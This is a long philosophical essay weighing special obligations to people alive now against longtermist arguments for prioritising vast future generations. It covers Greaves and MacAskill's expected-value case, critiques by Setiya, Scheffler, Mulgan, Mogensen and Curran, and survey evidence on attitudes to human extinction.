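# Do special obligations to present people outweigh concern for vast future generations?

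## The question and the impartial case for the far future

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders start from the number of people who may live after us, which could be many thousands of times the number alive today. Most people, however, think they owe more to their families, friends and fellow citizens than to strangers, and people in the far future are strangers to us. Philosophers disagree about how much extra weight these special obligations carry and whether they would change what we ought to do.

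Suppose a government has $1 billion to give away. It can buy bednets for regions with malaria, which would save about 250,000 lives, or it can fund research and policy work that slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. The AI grant will very probably make no difference, but if it does, the beneficiaries will include everyone who lives afterwards.

A *special obligation* is a duty that someone owes to particular people because of a relationship with them, as parents do to their children. *Partiality* is giving some people's interests more weight because of one's own relation to them, without holding that they matter more in themselves. Someone with *impartial concern* gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and whenever they live. Partiality does not obviously favour the nets. To a taxpayer in Ohio, the people the nets would save are strangers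 in another country, whose main tie to the taxpayer is being alive at the same time.

To compare a near-certain benefit with an unlikely one, longtermists usually use *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021) gives the example of a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. The expected value of the AI grant depends heavily on whether it is a loss when happy people never come to exist. On a *person-affecting view* it is no loss, because an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. A further puzzle, the *non-identity problem*, arises because a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so changes who will exist. People who live in 2200 after a reckless policy may owe their existence to it, which makes it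 hard to say that the policy harmed them.

### From Bostrom to Greaves and MacAskill

The modern argument began within utilitarianism. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Safety therefore matters far more than speed, because extinction would eliminate the whole future while a delay would lose only a tiny part of it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued that even a minute reduction in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, has very high expected value.

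In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead relied less on utilitarianism and argued from somewhat broader assumptions that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. That covers more than survival, because a civilisation can last a very long time with bad values or institutions. Greaves and Tarsney cite the thesis in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* as an early statement of strong longtermism.

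Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest version of the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper that later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). Their main thesis concerns what is best. In the most important decisions that people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, meaning from roughly a hundred years onwards, and does much more good there than in the near future. They hold that the available long-term benefits are many times larger than the near-term ones, which may still be large. To reach a claim about what we ought to do, they need a separate argument based on how high the stakes are.

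One premise is that when something happens does not matter in itself. Greaves and colleagues ask us to choose between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now. It seems clear to them that we should save the two. Anyone who disagrees merely because the two suffer later has a *pure time preference*. We have good reason to prefer a pound today to a pound in ten years, because we expect to be richer by then and an extra pound will do less for us, but pain is no less bad for happening later.

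Greaves and MacAskill admit that their case needs this premise. At a discount rate of only 1% a year, a life a thousand years away would count for about one 21,000th of a life today, and the far future would add almost nothing to the total. They report a near-consensus among moral philosophers for a rate of zero. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists on discounting, 38% agreed with the zero-rate view. Greaves and MacAskill discuss partiality towards one's contemporaries only in a footnote, where they judge that plausible versions of it would not discount the future steeply enough to undermine the argument.

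Another premise is that we can affect the far future in a foreseeable way. The effects of most actions become unpredictable within years, and one might expect them to fade. Greaves and colleagues respond by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy green. While the wind pushes the ball back and forth across the turf, we can predict little about where a nudge now will leave it in an hour. But if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is a similarly lasting state, and so might be a world under the permanent control of an AI system or of a dictator who uses one. An action that changes the chance of entering such a state therefore has lasting effects.

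### The arithmetic

The remaining premise concerns the size of the future. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and ten billion people live in each century, then 10¹⁴ people (100 trillion) are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill also consider larger futures, in which a settled Solar System might hold 10²⁷ lives and a settled Milky Way 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds can be conscious. These figures differ by so many powers of ten that the expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenario to which a person gives any real credence. A 0.01% credence in a settled Milky Way, without digital minds, adds 10³² expected lives.

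Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. They recognise that this figure depends on speculative scenarios, so they repeat their calculations with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ that excludes space settlement and digital minds.

For the near-term side of the comparison they use bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century. That is cautious by the standard of the surveys they cite, where the median answer was 5%. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases in which it would otherwise happen. One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, or a 1 in 100,000 chance that the money averts a catastrophe. On the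 restricted estimate:

0.001 × 0.01 × 10¹⁴ = 10⁹ lives for $1 billion, or 100 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill make similar calculations for pandemic preparedness and for detecting large asteroids. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100.

| Expected future people | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 | 0.025 |
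| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only the AI work beats the nets. This is awkward because the AI figure has the weakest evidence behind it, while the asteroid figure has the firmest. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide estimates for AI safety work. The 1% success rate is a judgement they made in 2021, when very little money went to the field, and they describe that neglect as crucial to their argument.

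Greaves and MacAskill also give assumptions under which the argument would fail. If we expect only 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and a $1 billion grant would reduce that risk by only 0.001% in relative terms, then the grant would save 10,000 lives in expectation. That is 0.001 lives per $100, one twenty-fifth of what the nets achieve. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable, though they grant that the matter is contentious. The argument fails only with all three assumptions together. If the relative reduction is set back to 1% and the other two assumptions stay the same, each $100 saves one life in expectation, forty times the figure for nets.

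On the restricted estimate, the AI grant does 4,000 times as much good as the nets, so a donor partial to present people would have to weight each present life 4,000 times as heavily as a future one to value the grant and the nets equally. On the main estimate, the factor is forty trillion.

Some people who accept expected value in ordinary cases are reluctant to apply it when a tiny chance of a vast benefit decides the matter. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways in which their argument might fail. They reply that 1 in 100,000 is not so tiny, since cyclists sensibly wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is about the risk of a 35-mile ride. The reply works better for governments than for individuals. A donor who gives $10,000, with a proportional effect, has a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe, and people take few everyday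 precautions at odds like that. Greaves and MacAskill add that the alternatives look bad too. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who rejects such gambles must either pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a minute increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C.

Person-affecting views also challenge this calculation. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, sets out restricted neutrality, on which extinction makes things neither better nor worse, other things equal. It holds that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. On such a view, the 10¹⁴ people in the restricted estimate don't count towards the case for asteroid detection, because if the asteroid strikes they never exist, and nobody is worse off for that.

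Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI risk is different because, in many of the scenarios that worry them, an AI system or a dictator takes control and a large population lives on, so the AI work would improve lives rather than add them. Different people would probably exist depending on whether the work succeeded, and on a strict person-affecting view, the two outcomes might not be comparable, but Greaves and MacAskill reject such strict views as implausible. Their answer covers only part of the risk, because an AI catastrophe that killed everyone and left no conscious beings behind would be an extinction like any other. Someone with a person-affecting view would have to exclude the future lives in those scenarios, which would lower the estimate of 100 lives per $100.

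### What MacAskill concedes to the present

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends, for a general audience, the weaker thesis that influencing the long-term future for the better is *a* key priority. He also gives two reasons to care more about people alive today. The first is that we have special relationships with family, friends and fellow citizens, and on the common-sense view, we may give them extra weight. The second is reciprocity. Teachers, shopkeepers and taxpayers have benefited us all our lives, which gives us a reason to repay them that we don't have for future people.

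MacAskill accepts both reasons but denies that they change his conclusion. He claims only that future people matter significantly, not that their interests should always get the same weight as those of present people. A parent can care more about her own children without ignoring the interests of strangers. MacAskill imagines that we discover Atlantis, a vast civilisation on the sea floor, and learn that the waste we dump is poisoning its citizens. We would have no ties or debts to them, but we would still have to take the poisoning seriously. In *The Case for Longtermism*, a newspaper essay from the same year, he adds that present and future interests often coincide. Clean energy and pandemic prevention, for instance, help both the living and future generations.

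The philosopher Julian Baggini thinks that the concession does change the conclusion. In *Save the Children's Children*, he writes that a parent who denies that other children have as much right to love and care is a moral monster, but so is a parent who gives her own child no more than the rest. He concludes that we have some responsibility to future people, but less than we have to those with whom we share our lives. MacAskill could agree with all of that, because a lesser responsibility could still require much more than we do now. Baggini does not say how much less we owe future people, and his objection succeeds only if the difference is large enough to offset how many of them there could be.

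MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* keeps the common-sense principles that we may favour our near and dear, must not violate rights for the greater good, and have no duty to bring happy people into existence. In a review of the book, Krister Bykvist argues that any duty to maximise long-term value must therefore be weak enough to yield to these principles. MacAskill doesn't specify how much more we could do for the future before coming into conflict with them, only that we should do much more than at present. He proposes that people who are unsure which of two moral principles is right should look for the best compromise, by weighing how much is at stake on each. Bykvist points out that this rule gives the far future a clear advantage, because so much is at stake there. If that is right, MacAskill allows partiality in principle but leaves it little influence over the largest decisions.

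Kieran Setiya's objection in *The New Moral Mathematics* does not depend on partiality. He allows that even people who reject utilitarianism and put their own families first have to think about numbers when they set out to help strangers. In his example, 8 trillion people are still to come, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 8 million lives in expectation, and a utilitarian should choose it over saving a million people today. This reasoning holds only if it is a loss when those 8 trillion people never exist, and Setiya holds that this rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" about population ethics. Many people are neutral about adding happy lives to the world. Bykvist, who is friendlier to MacAskill's book, agrees that MacAskill is asking for a large revision of common sense, since we ordinarily think of helping as making things better *for* someone.

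MacAskill argues against neutrality by imagining a couple who can have no child, a child in poor health or, if they wait, a different child in good health. If each birth is exactly as good as no birth, the two births must be equally good, but they plainly are not. Setiya replies that neutrality makes each birth *on a par* with childlessness, a looser relation than exact equality. Two options can both be on a par with a third while one is better than the other.

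The best answer to Setiya is Richard Yetter Chappell's argument that neutrality has problems of its own. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, he writes that neutrality implies that a future utopia is no better in prospect than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for people already alive could make up for the end of all future life. Setiya rejects the total view because it leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in utopia. But neutrality does not rank the utopia higher either, because it puts the two on a par. No one is neutral about extra happy years within a single life, either.

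Chappell makes a good case that the end of humanity would be a great loss, but this doesn't show that every additional life adds its full value to the total, which the arithmetic depends on. He is hopeful about theories on which the value of an extra life varies with how many others there are. If later lives add less and less, extinction could still be a disaster, but we couldn't calculate the loss by simply multiplying the value of one life by 10¹⁴.

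### Ord's other grounds

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a colleague of MacAskill's, estimates that humanity has about a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The size of the future is one of his reasons for preventing such a catastrophe, but several of the others do not depend on impartial concern for people who do not yet exist.

The plainest reason to prevent human extinction is that a catastrophe that ended humanity soon would kill everyone now alive, including everyone to whom we have special obligations. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them all is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, while $1 billion of mosquito nets saves 250,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious figures, then, concern for the living alone would favour the nets, though a success rate of 4% instead of 1% would reverse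 the result.

Ord also appeals to the past. Earlier generations left us language, farming, medicine and law. We cannot repay them, but we can pass these things on, and we would destroy them if we let humanity end. Kaczmarek and Beard develop a more precise version of this argument in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* They argue that when someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty required, so that others can achieve some greater good, those others wrong her if they fail to pursue it. We may therefore owe it to people who made such sacrifices to prevent extinction. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has questioned whether that duty follows.

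Ord also gives a reason based on character. He suggests that we can judge humanity much as we judge a person, and that a civilisation which gambles its entire future for short-term gain lacks prudence and patience. Like the debt to the past, this is a reason against recklessness about human survival, and both would still apply if the future held a million times fewer people. But because neither reason grows in proportion to the number of future people, the government cannot use them to decide how many malaria deaths to accept in exchange for a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

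## Views that ground duties to posterity in attachment, rules or shared institutions

Several philosophers agree with longtermists that humanity's future matters a great deal, but deny that it matters because of how much well-being it could contain. Samuel Scheffler appeals to what living people already value, Tim Mulgan to the rules a society would do best to teach, and others to institutions that outlast their members. If they are right, what we owe to posterity need not increase in proportion to the number of people who may live in the future.

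### Scheffler and the collective afterlife

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses the word "afterlife" for the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks us to imagine living out a normal lifespan knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks most of us would feel dismay. Few of us would be indifferent because we won't be there to see it, and few would weigh the joy that would end against the suffering to decide whether the collision was bad on balance. Much of what we do would also seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher, for instance, works towards a cure that may be decades away, and the point of finding it is to spare people the disease for a long time afterwards.

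Some of that dismay would be grief for the people the asteroid would kill. To set this grief aside, Scheffler uses a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last recorded birth was more than twenty-five years ago. Nobody dies early, but humanity will end with the people now alive. Scheffler finds it plausible that people would grow apathetic and lose confidence in many of their activities, perhaps even in pleasures that seem unrelated to the future, such as reading or good food. He admits that this is speculation and makes exceptions for relief from severe pain and, to a large extent, for friendship.

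Everyone alive today will be dead fairly soon, and we don't treat this as a catastrophe, but we would see universal infertility as one. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. He argues that the last generation would still see a catastrophe if robots could care for them in old age, so their reaction isn't simply a fear of having nobody to nurse them.

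Tina Rulli (2021), in *On value dependence and meliorative projects*, asks why humanity could not face its end as some individuals do, still finding much value in life with little time left. A defender of Scheffler can reply that a dying researcher's colleagues will carry on the research, while the last generation's work ends with it. This reply applies well to cancer research but much less to a concert or a good meal.

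In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler sets out four kinds of reason to care about posterity. We have reasons of *interest* because many of our activities have value only as part of something that continues after us, so we need successors if our own lives are to be worthwhile. Reasons of *love* come from an attachment to humanity, which makes its end a loss to us in its own right. Reasons of *valuation* concern other things we treasure, such as music, friendship and jokes, which would vanish with humanity. Valuing them involves wanting them to last. Reasons of *reciprocity* arise because later people depend on us for the conditions they live in, and we depend on them for our confidence that what we do is worthwhile. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in their review of the book, find this last kind elusive and suggest that love may underlie the other three.

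These reasons support continuing the chain of generations in conditions that allow people to flourish, but not creating as many happy people as possible. Meijers and Wolters think the view may imply that the number of future people does not matter, provided those who live flourish. If so, a settled Solar System with 10²⁷ people would not matter ten trillion times as much as a future of 10¹⁴ people on Earth. R. Jay Wallace adds that loving humanity, understood as a species with a history and a culture, gives us no direct reason to care how individual future people fare. This leaves a gap, since a civilisation could have a glorious culture and treat many of its members badly. Scheffler leaves a role for beneficence, which could help to fill it.

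One attraction of the view is that it may motivate people more than beneficence does. Murder, for example, is much rarer than failing to give to life-saving charities (New Statesman, 2020). Scheffler suggests in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2021) that reasons of attachment can work alongside moral ones. Meijers and Wolters worry that reasons of attachment are weak by comparison. People in rich countries may have non-moral reasons to end global poverty, but these are trivial beside the badness of poverty itself. They also explain how the reasons could be weightier. If justice requires us to protect our contemporaries' capacity to lead good lives, and those lives depend on there being successors, then we owe it to *present* people to look after the future.

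Greaves thinks that Scheffler's view is closer to utilitarianism than he supposes. Saying that we love humanity reports that we care about it, Greaves argues, but doesn't explain why we should. If the explanation is that humanity is worth loving, then our reasons seem to be the familiar impartial ones. Reasons of interest look independent of impartial reasons only if we read them as self-interested, and Greaves finds it repellent to dwell on the meaning of one's own life when quadrillions of others are at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading, holding that humanity's survival is in our interest partly because humanity already matters to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing new.

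Scheffler's best answer is that attachments create reasons of their own. A friend's good qualities may explain why she deserves your friendship, but they don't explain why you have more reason to help her than to help equally admirable strangers. His view can also lead to different conclusions from a utilitarian one. Suppose humanity died out and a new species of intelligent beings, just as numerous and happy, took its place. A utilitarian would see no loss in the exchange. Scheffler says the newcomers might console us somewhat, but he doubts we would find this as good as the survival of our own species. This difference, however, gives no reason to care to someone who feels no attachment to humanity.

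Avram Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, disputes the claim that future people matter more to us than our own survival. We expect to die but to have successors, whereas the people in James's novel expect to die without any, so their despair may come from the two losses together. Hiller compares a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is no disaster while the oranges remain, but losing the oranges as well is fatal. That does not make oranges more valuable, because the same would be true of the apples if the oranges were lost first. A fairer test would be a choice between the world as it is and one in which the present generation lives on indefinitely but has no successors. Hiller suspects that most people would choose to live on.

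Hiller is right that the comparison does not follow, but the four kinds of reason do not depend on it. They require only that we care a great deal whether humanity continues, given that we are going to die. Even someone who chose to live on could care about that, because an undying generation would keep the cancer research, the music and humanity itself going. Hiller also objects that a concern that depends on our being mortal may not be among our deepest values, and he takes our record on climate change as a sign that we care little about posterity. But we are mortal, and we have to make choices about a future we mostly will not live to see.

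### Mulgan's rules

Tim Mulgan (2006) looks for a theory that limits what we must sacrifice but does not depend on how attached anyone feels to humanity. In *Future People*, he starts from three judgements that he thinks any acceptable theory must respect. It is wrong to create, for no good reason, a child whose life will contain nothing but suffering. It is wrong for the present generation to needlessly inflict great suffering on later ones. And people have no general duty to have children or to refrain from having them.

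Mulgan rejects person-affecting theories because of the non-identity problem: they cannot condemn a reckless policy if its supposed victims would never have existed without it. Simple consequentialism, which requires each act to have the best available results, avoids this problem because it compares outcomes and needs no identifiable victim. But it leaves people very little freedom to decide whether to have children. It would require a well-off couple to stay childless if they could do more good by giving away the money they would spend raising a child. It could require another couple to have a child they did not want.

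Mulgan therefore turns to *rule consequentialism*. On this view, we should follow the set of rules that would have the best results if a whole society taught it to the next generation and most people internalised it. Difficulty in teaching a rule counts against it, and Mulgan thinks rules that go against strong inclinations are very hard to teach. People want to decide for themselves whether to have children, and parents naturally favour their own, so a code that made every birth depend on the overall good would be hard to teach. He uses similar reasoning to let people pursue their own goals and give some priority to their own group. In public policy, his code would have each generation leave the next no worse off than itself, and better off if possible. It would not require the largest or happiest population possible.

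Mulgan calls the resulting rule for parents the Flexible Lexical Rule. People may have a child if they want one, as long as they are reasonably sure that it will have a fairly successful and autonomous life by the standards of its culture, and very sure that its life will be worth living. The well-off couple may therefore have their child and keep their money. They need not wait a year, even if they would then have a different child with a somewhat better life. But they may not knowingly have a child whose life would be only just worth living, even though this would harm nobody on a person-affecting view. Most people would probably agree with all three verdicts.

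Rivka Weinberg, in a review of *Future People*, finds the rule reasonable but doubts Mulgan's argument for it. She argues that the non-identity problem affects only theories that need an identified victim. A theory can instead compare how people would fare under one rule with how people, perhaps different people, would fare under another. John Rawls's theory of justice works this way, so she thinks Mulgan dismisses it too quickly.

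Weinberg's more damaging criticism is that Mulgan repeatedly relies on the burden of teaching moral rules to keep them from becoming too demanding, but does not show how large that burden is. Children who grew up with demanding rules might find them obvious, and even burdensome teaching might be worthwhile. The number of future lives at stake makes this problem worse, because a code that cut the risk of extinction even slightly could justify a great deal of unwelcome moral education. A rule consequentialist who counts those lives in full therefore cannot assume that the best rules will require little of the living.

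Mulgan himself thinks his rules demand too much of those who comply when many others ignore them, so he divides morality into two realms. In the *realm of reciprocity*, members of a moral community deal with one another as agents, and rule consequentialism applies. The *realm of necessity* covers the basic needs of people outside that community, including future generations who do not belong to it. There he favours simple consequentialism, which leaves little room for personal prerogatives. So the freedom Mulgan gives parents may offer people today little protection against the claims of the far future, at least where basic needs are at stake.

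### Savings and communities across generations

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks how much each generation should save for the next. He imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society or which generation they belong to. Because they are all contemporaries, and nothing they do can change what earlier generations saved, they might choose to save nothing. Rawls at first avoided this by supposing that they care about their descendants, an assumption Mulgan calls ad hoc. In later work he had them choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. This *just savings principle* requires each generation to pass on enough wealth, knowledge and culture to build just institutions and then to maintain them. Poor societies may save less, and once just institutions are secure, a society need not keep getting richer. Rawls refuses to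 maximise total well-being over time because that could demand huge sacrifices from poorer early generations to benefit richer later ones. But his principle assumes there will be a next generation, and it gives little guidance on how much we should spend to ensure this.

Other philosophers ground duties to posterity in membership of a political community, which Edmund Burke described as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Avner de-Shalit, in *Why Posterity Matters* (1995), argues that members who share and debate a set of values form one community across generations and owe one another justice. He thinks these obligations weaken as values diverge, so that we owe people in the remote future only basic humanity. Janna Thompson, in *Intergenerational Justice* (2009), argues that citizens who make demands on their successors, such as keeping treaties and looking after what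 they have built, must accept similar demands from their predecessors. They must also hand on institutions that can meet such demands. Both accounts make concern for posterity a special obligation, so special obligations no longer favour only the living. However, they still favour one's own country, and on de-Shalit's account they are weakest in the remote future, where longtermists expect most of the value to lie.

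Thompson's argument resembles Kaczmarek and Beard's argument from the sacrifices of past people. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without support, that coming into existence is an important benefit. Thompson does not need that assumption when she discusses what we owe to successors who will exist anyway, but her argument then has less bearing on extinction.

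Governments have begun to write duties of this kind into law and international declarations. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to set well-being objectives and to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and reviews their work, but cannot overrule them. In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which member states commit to considering the long-term effects of their policies. The declaration is not legally binding, and the Assembly plans to review progress in the session that begins in 2028. Neither text ranks future people above or below the living, or includes a rule for cases in which money for one group must come from the other.

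### What people think about extinction

Scheffler's argument depends on how people would react to the end of humanity, and psychologists have started to ask them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Far more people die in the first step, but only the second rules out recovery, so anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad should pick the second.

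The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to the standard question or to one of four variations. They then repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table gives the percentage who judged the step from 80% to 100% to be worse, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
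| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, very good future | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, most people did not see extinction as uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the immediate victims and overlooked the long-term consequences. Among people who regard existential risk as the most important cause, 86% saw extinction as uniquely bad on the standard question, though only 28 of them answered it.

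The sterility version is close to Scheffler's infertility case, because nobody dies. In Britain it doubled the share of participants who saw extinction as uniquely bad, though the share was still under half, and in the United States the increase was not statistically significant. This is at best weak support for Scheffler, but the researchers asked participants to compare two disasters, not whether their own lives would lose their point.

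*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In the three surveys that included the question, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when participants in another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

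American participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%, but their median threshold for making extinction the top priority was 30%. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked some participants first about a risk to a city of one million people, which lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%. They gave others 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Neither group then gave extinction a higher priority relative to other issues. Special concern for people alive today might explain this, but Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine it closely.

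Americans in one of these studies rated the loss of all human progress and the failure to protect future generations among the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad. In a separate project, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. That preference is closer to Scheffler's hope for an unbroken chain of generations than to a wish for as many happy lives as possible.

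## How much extra weight can present people claim?

On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, bednets match the AI grant only if a present life counts 4,000 times as much as a future one. Most defenders of special obligations don't say how much more a present life counts, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree with longtermists about what to fund. Greaves and MacAskill try to settle the matter without a figure by arguing that when enough is at stake, even people who reject utilitarianism should accept a duty to do roughly what is best.

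### From what is best to what we ought to do

Doing what is best is not always a duty. Most non-utilitarians accept *side-constraints*, which bar acts such as killing even when they would do more good. They also accept *prerogatives*, which are permissions to favour ourselves or our own at some cost to the overall good. Greaves and MacAskill therefore need two premises:

- When the stakes are very high, there are no serious side-constraints and the prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose a near-best option.
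- The most important decisions we face today are like that.

To support the first premise, they point out that in wartime people plausibly lose their usual permission to enjoy luxuries, live with their families or even avoid serious risks to their lives. The premise is fairly modest, because it doesn't rule out that a parent may always save her own child, or that torture is always wrong.

The second premise is most plausible for a donor who has already decided how much to give. Moving the money from nets to AI safety violates no side-constraint and requires little sacrifice from the donor. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure how much a person or a society should give in total. But even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, they think rich societies are nowhere near it.

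Special obligations appear in neither premise. A prerogative permits a parent to favour her child, while a special obligation requires her to. Greaves and MacAskill could extend the first premise to cover minor special obligations, but they would have to say which ones are minor. This matters little for the nets, since a rich country has at most a weak special obligation to people in malarial regions abroad. It would matter much more if the money came from the country's own hospitals.

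### Claims that may not add up

In *Staking Our Future* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects a broader principle from an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which says that we ought to do whatever is best when the stakes are high. He uses T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, who is stuck under equipment in a television transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. We can free him only by taking the last hour of a World Cup match off the air. Many people think we should free him however many viewers are watching.

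Yet with enough viewers, leaving Jones there may be the better outcome. Sparing a much larger group a slightly milder pain would be better than sparing Jones. Sparing an even larger group a still milder pain would be better again, and if we repeat this step often enough, we reach the viewers' annoyance. So an outcome can be better by any amount without our having a duty to bring it about.

Mogensen denies that the same series of steps shows that we *ought* to leave Jones there, because duties do not carry over from step to step in this way. For example, we ought to divert a runaway train from five people towards one rather than let it kill the five. We ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone into its path, even if she would survive with a life barely worth living. But if the same person would be hit either way, it is false that we ought to kill her by diverting the train rather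 than push her and leave her alive.

Greaves and MacAskill's later premise is narrower, but the Jones case seems to be a problem for it too, because no obvious side-constraint or prerogative counts against leaving him there.

Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses this kind of case to object to longtermism. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. But each patient can say that she will die without Arthur's help, while each of the 100 million would lose only a 1 in 2 million chance of rescue.

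Some philosophers let smaller claims add up to outweigh a larger one if each is serious enough by comparison, as paralysis is compared with death. To test whether claims to avoid tiny risks qualify, Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across the road. If he goes to help, there is a very small risk that a car will kill him. It would be wrong for Harry not to help, so his claim to avoid the risk cannot compete with the child's claim to be saved. Curran concludes that 100 million such claims do not outweigh the claims of the ten patients.

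Arthur cannot justify letting the ten patients die by citing the 50 expected deaths. The catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, and he is almost certain that treating the patients will lead to nobody's death. He could give the patients that justification if each person's risk were independent of everyone else's, because he could then expect about 50 more deaths if he treated them.

Curran's argument favours people whom we can help with near-certainty, not present people as such, since the 100 million are alive too. It also strengthens the case for bed nets. Each net lowers a sleeper's risk of death only modestly, but the risks are largely independent, so someone who buys enough nets can expect to save lives. In a separate chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that longtermism also largely conflicts with contractualism, the view that we must be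 able to justify our acts to each person they affect.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that such objections would also rule out duties that people do have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or someone deciding whether to reduce their carbon footprint, can offer any other individual only a tiny expected benefit, yet at least some such people have a duty to act. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of these people gives up a chance to save many identified lives.

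Disaster prevention is a harder case for Curran, because governments pay for it with money that could have treated patients. Curran acknowledges that her argument may count against such spending, and that some readers will take this as a reason to let small claims add up. Mogensen rejects any rule that puts saving one person for certain ahead of giving any number of people a small chance of being saved, because it would require us to treat one dying patient rather than vaccinate a population and save millions. Curran can avoid that result when we confidently expect the vaccine to save lives, but not when it protects against an unlikely pandemic.

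### Better lives for different people

Mogensen's main objection comes from the non-identity problem. Even if a policy raises average well-being centuries from now without adding to the population, it makes nobody better off, because the people living those better lives would not otherwise have existed.

In Mogensen's example, Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, and if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers well-being and that Hiroko will be equally happy whatever she does. Many people think she ought to wait. But she could permissibly have the blind child if the only alternative were having no child, and she could permissibly have no child if the only alternative were having the sighted one. These two permissions make it hard to explain why she may not choose the blind child over the sighted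 one. Mogensen concludes that waiting would be better, but that one can reasonably deny that she has a duty to wait.

Much more is at stake in the far future than in one pregnancy. Mogensen answers this objection by saying that if Hiroko faced the same choice repeatedly, she could presumably make it the same way each time, and the lost well-being would grow without limit. This is the weakest step in his argument, because being allowed to turn down any one appeal for charity does not imply that we may turn down every appeal for a lifetime.

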